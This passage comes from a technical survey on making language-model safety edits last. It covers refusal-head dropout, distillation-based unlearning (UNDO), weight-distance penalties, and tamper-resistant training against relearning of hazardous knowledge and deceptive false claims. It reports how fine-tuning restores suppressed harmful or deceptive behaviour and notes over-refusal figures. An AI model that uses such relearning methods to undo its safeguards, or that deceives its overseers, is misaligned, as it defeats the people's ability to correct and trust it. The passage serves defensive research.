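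| Qwen-7B | 81–100 / 0–2 | 54.3 / 54.2 | 54.2 / 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 75–100 / 0.7–21 | 14.5 / 13.3 | 69.9 / 70.0 |

Over-refusal barely changed, unlike with many of the edits in earlier sections. Removing heads also raised the rate of harmful answers much more gradually than before. But the table compares the trained models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned the same way without dropout, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dropout. Huang and colleagues report that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 led to overfitting and a notable loss of usefulness.

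These results cover new prompts and disabled heads. The main experiments did not include further fine-tuning, and spreading refusal over many heads may not protect against it, since training can change all of them at once. ASGuard's fine-tuning stage also pushes a model to refuse without relying on the disabled heads, but it disables a few chosen heads instead of random ones.

### Distilling a suppressed model into a new one

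Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's next-token probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to distinguish what a model does from what its weights make easy to relearn. They trained a model that had learned English and Korean to match the outputs of a model that had learned only English, using text in both languages. The bilingual model matched those outputs almost perfectly, but it relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and matched the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

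Identical behavior therefore doesn't imply equal durability, and the starting weights make the difference. This suggests a two-step procedure, which first suppresses the ability in the original model and then trains a new model from random weights on

L(θ) = average of KL(P_suppressed ‖ P_θ)

where KL measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the suppressed model's. The student can learn only what the suppressed model's outputs reveal. In tests with Korean and with multiplication and division, students relearned the missing ability much more slowly than the suppressed models they had copied.

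Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α controls how much of the old model remains. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.35. Larger values of α made relearning slower but repair took more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The suppression methods that needed less computation lost most of their effect under relearning, while UNDO held up reasonably well after 500 steps.

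The noise mattered less than α. With β = 0, UNDO multiplies every weight by 1 − α, which damps the whole model. Lee and colleagues used this form on Gemma-2-2B, with a factor of 0.75, to suppress hazardous knowledge. It slowed relearning in all their tests, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some competing methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect that the repair stage was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. Here damping adds durability because it disturbs the whole model and distillation then rebuilds only the wanted behavior. Damping a few components without distillation would not have the same effect.

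Lee and colleagues suppressed the behavior in their teacher models by further training, not by ablation or scaling. In principle the procedure should work with any teacher, including one suppressed only by an inference-time mask, because the student copies the teacher's outputs and does not contain the mask. But the teacher must suppress the behavior well. In the arithmetic test, a teacher produced with RMU had 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for another method. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

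### Keeping the weights away from the original

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that predicts durability. They made image classifiers forget unusual pictures of airplanes, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the other images alone then raised it to nearly 100% for several methods. A model that had never trained on the forgotten pictures stayed near 50%. The fragile methods had moved the weights only a short distance from the original model, so the researchers added a reward for distance. In simplified form, the training minimizes

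L(θ) = L_retain(θ) − λ·|θ − θ₀|

where θ₀ is the original model's weights and λ sets the strength of the reward. This made relearning much harder, as did adding random noise to all the weights and then fine-tuning. The most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

Zeroing a weight moves it twice as far as halving it. Because total distance is calculated from the squares of these changes, halving would have to cover four times as many equally large weights to move the model as far. This would favor hard ablation if distance were enough to make a change last, but Chen and colleagues show that distance alone is a poor guide in language models. They added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until its weights had moved nearly as far as under FRP, yet its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions hardly changed.

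Their own predictor measures whether the changes fall on the right weights. With D as the squared change in each weight, it is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

which is high when an edit concentrates on weights that matter for the forgotten material and avoids those that matter for the rest. Across 30 edited models, its rank correlation with the amount relearned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Leaving out the models made with FRP, which uses the same two scores, gave −0.74 and −0.10. The predictor is better at separating concentrated edits from diffuse ones than at ranking diffuse edits against each other.

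Another approach is to simulate relearning while training the model to resist it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, TAR, which aims to withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps. It added no resistance in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. Tang and Khanna adapted it to deception. At each step they simulate 16 steps of restoring training, which turn the weights θ into θ', and then adjust θ to lower

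−log P(honest answer; θ')

for prompts with and without pressure. After this training, ten restoring steps brought the rate of false claims only to 4.0% in QwQ-32B and 10.7% in the other model, compared with 65.2% and 82.5% without it.

The protection did not extend far beyond the simulated attack. It failed in QwQ-32B when the restoring data grew from ten examples to 25, and in both models when the restoring steps were three times as large as in the simulation. Each training step took ten times as much computation, and QwQ-32B followed harmless system-prompt instructions 70.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% without the extra protection and 94.2% in the original model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found a similar trade-off in unlearning that targets neurons. A weak penalty left the model highly vulnerable to relearning, while a penalty 100 times as strong improved resistance but lowered accuracy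 on questions the model was supposed to keep answering.
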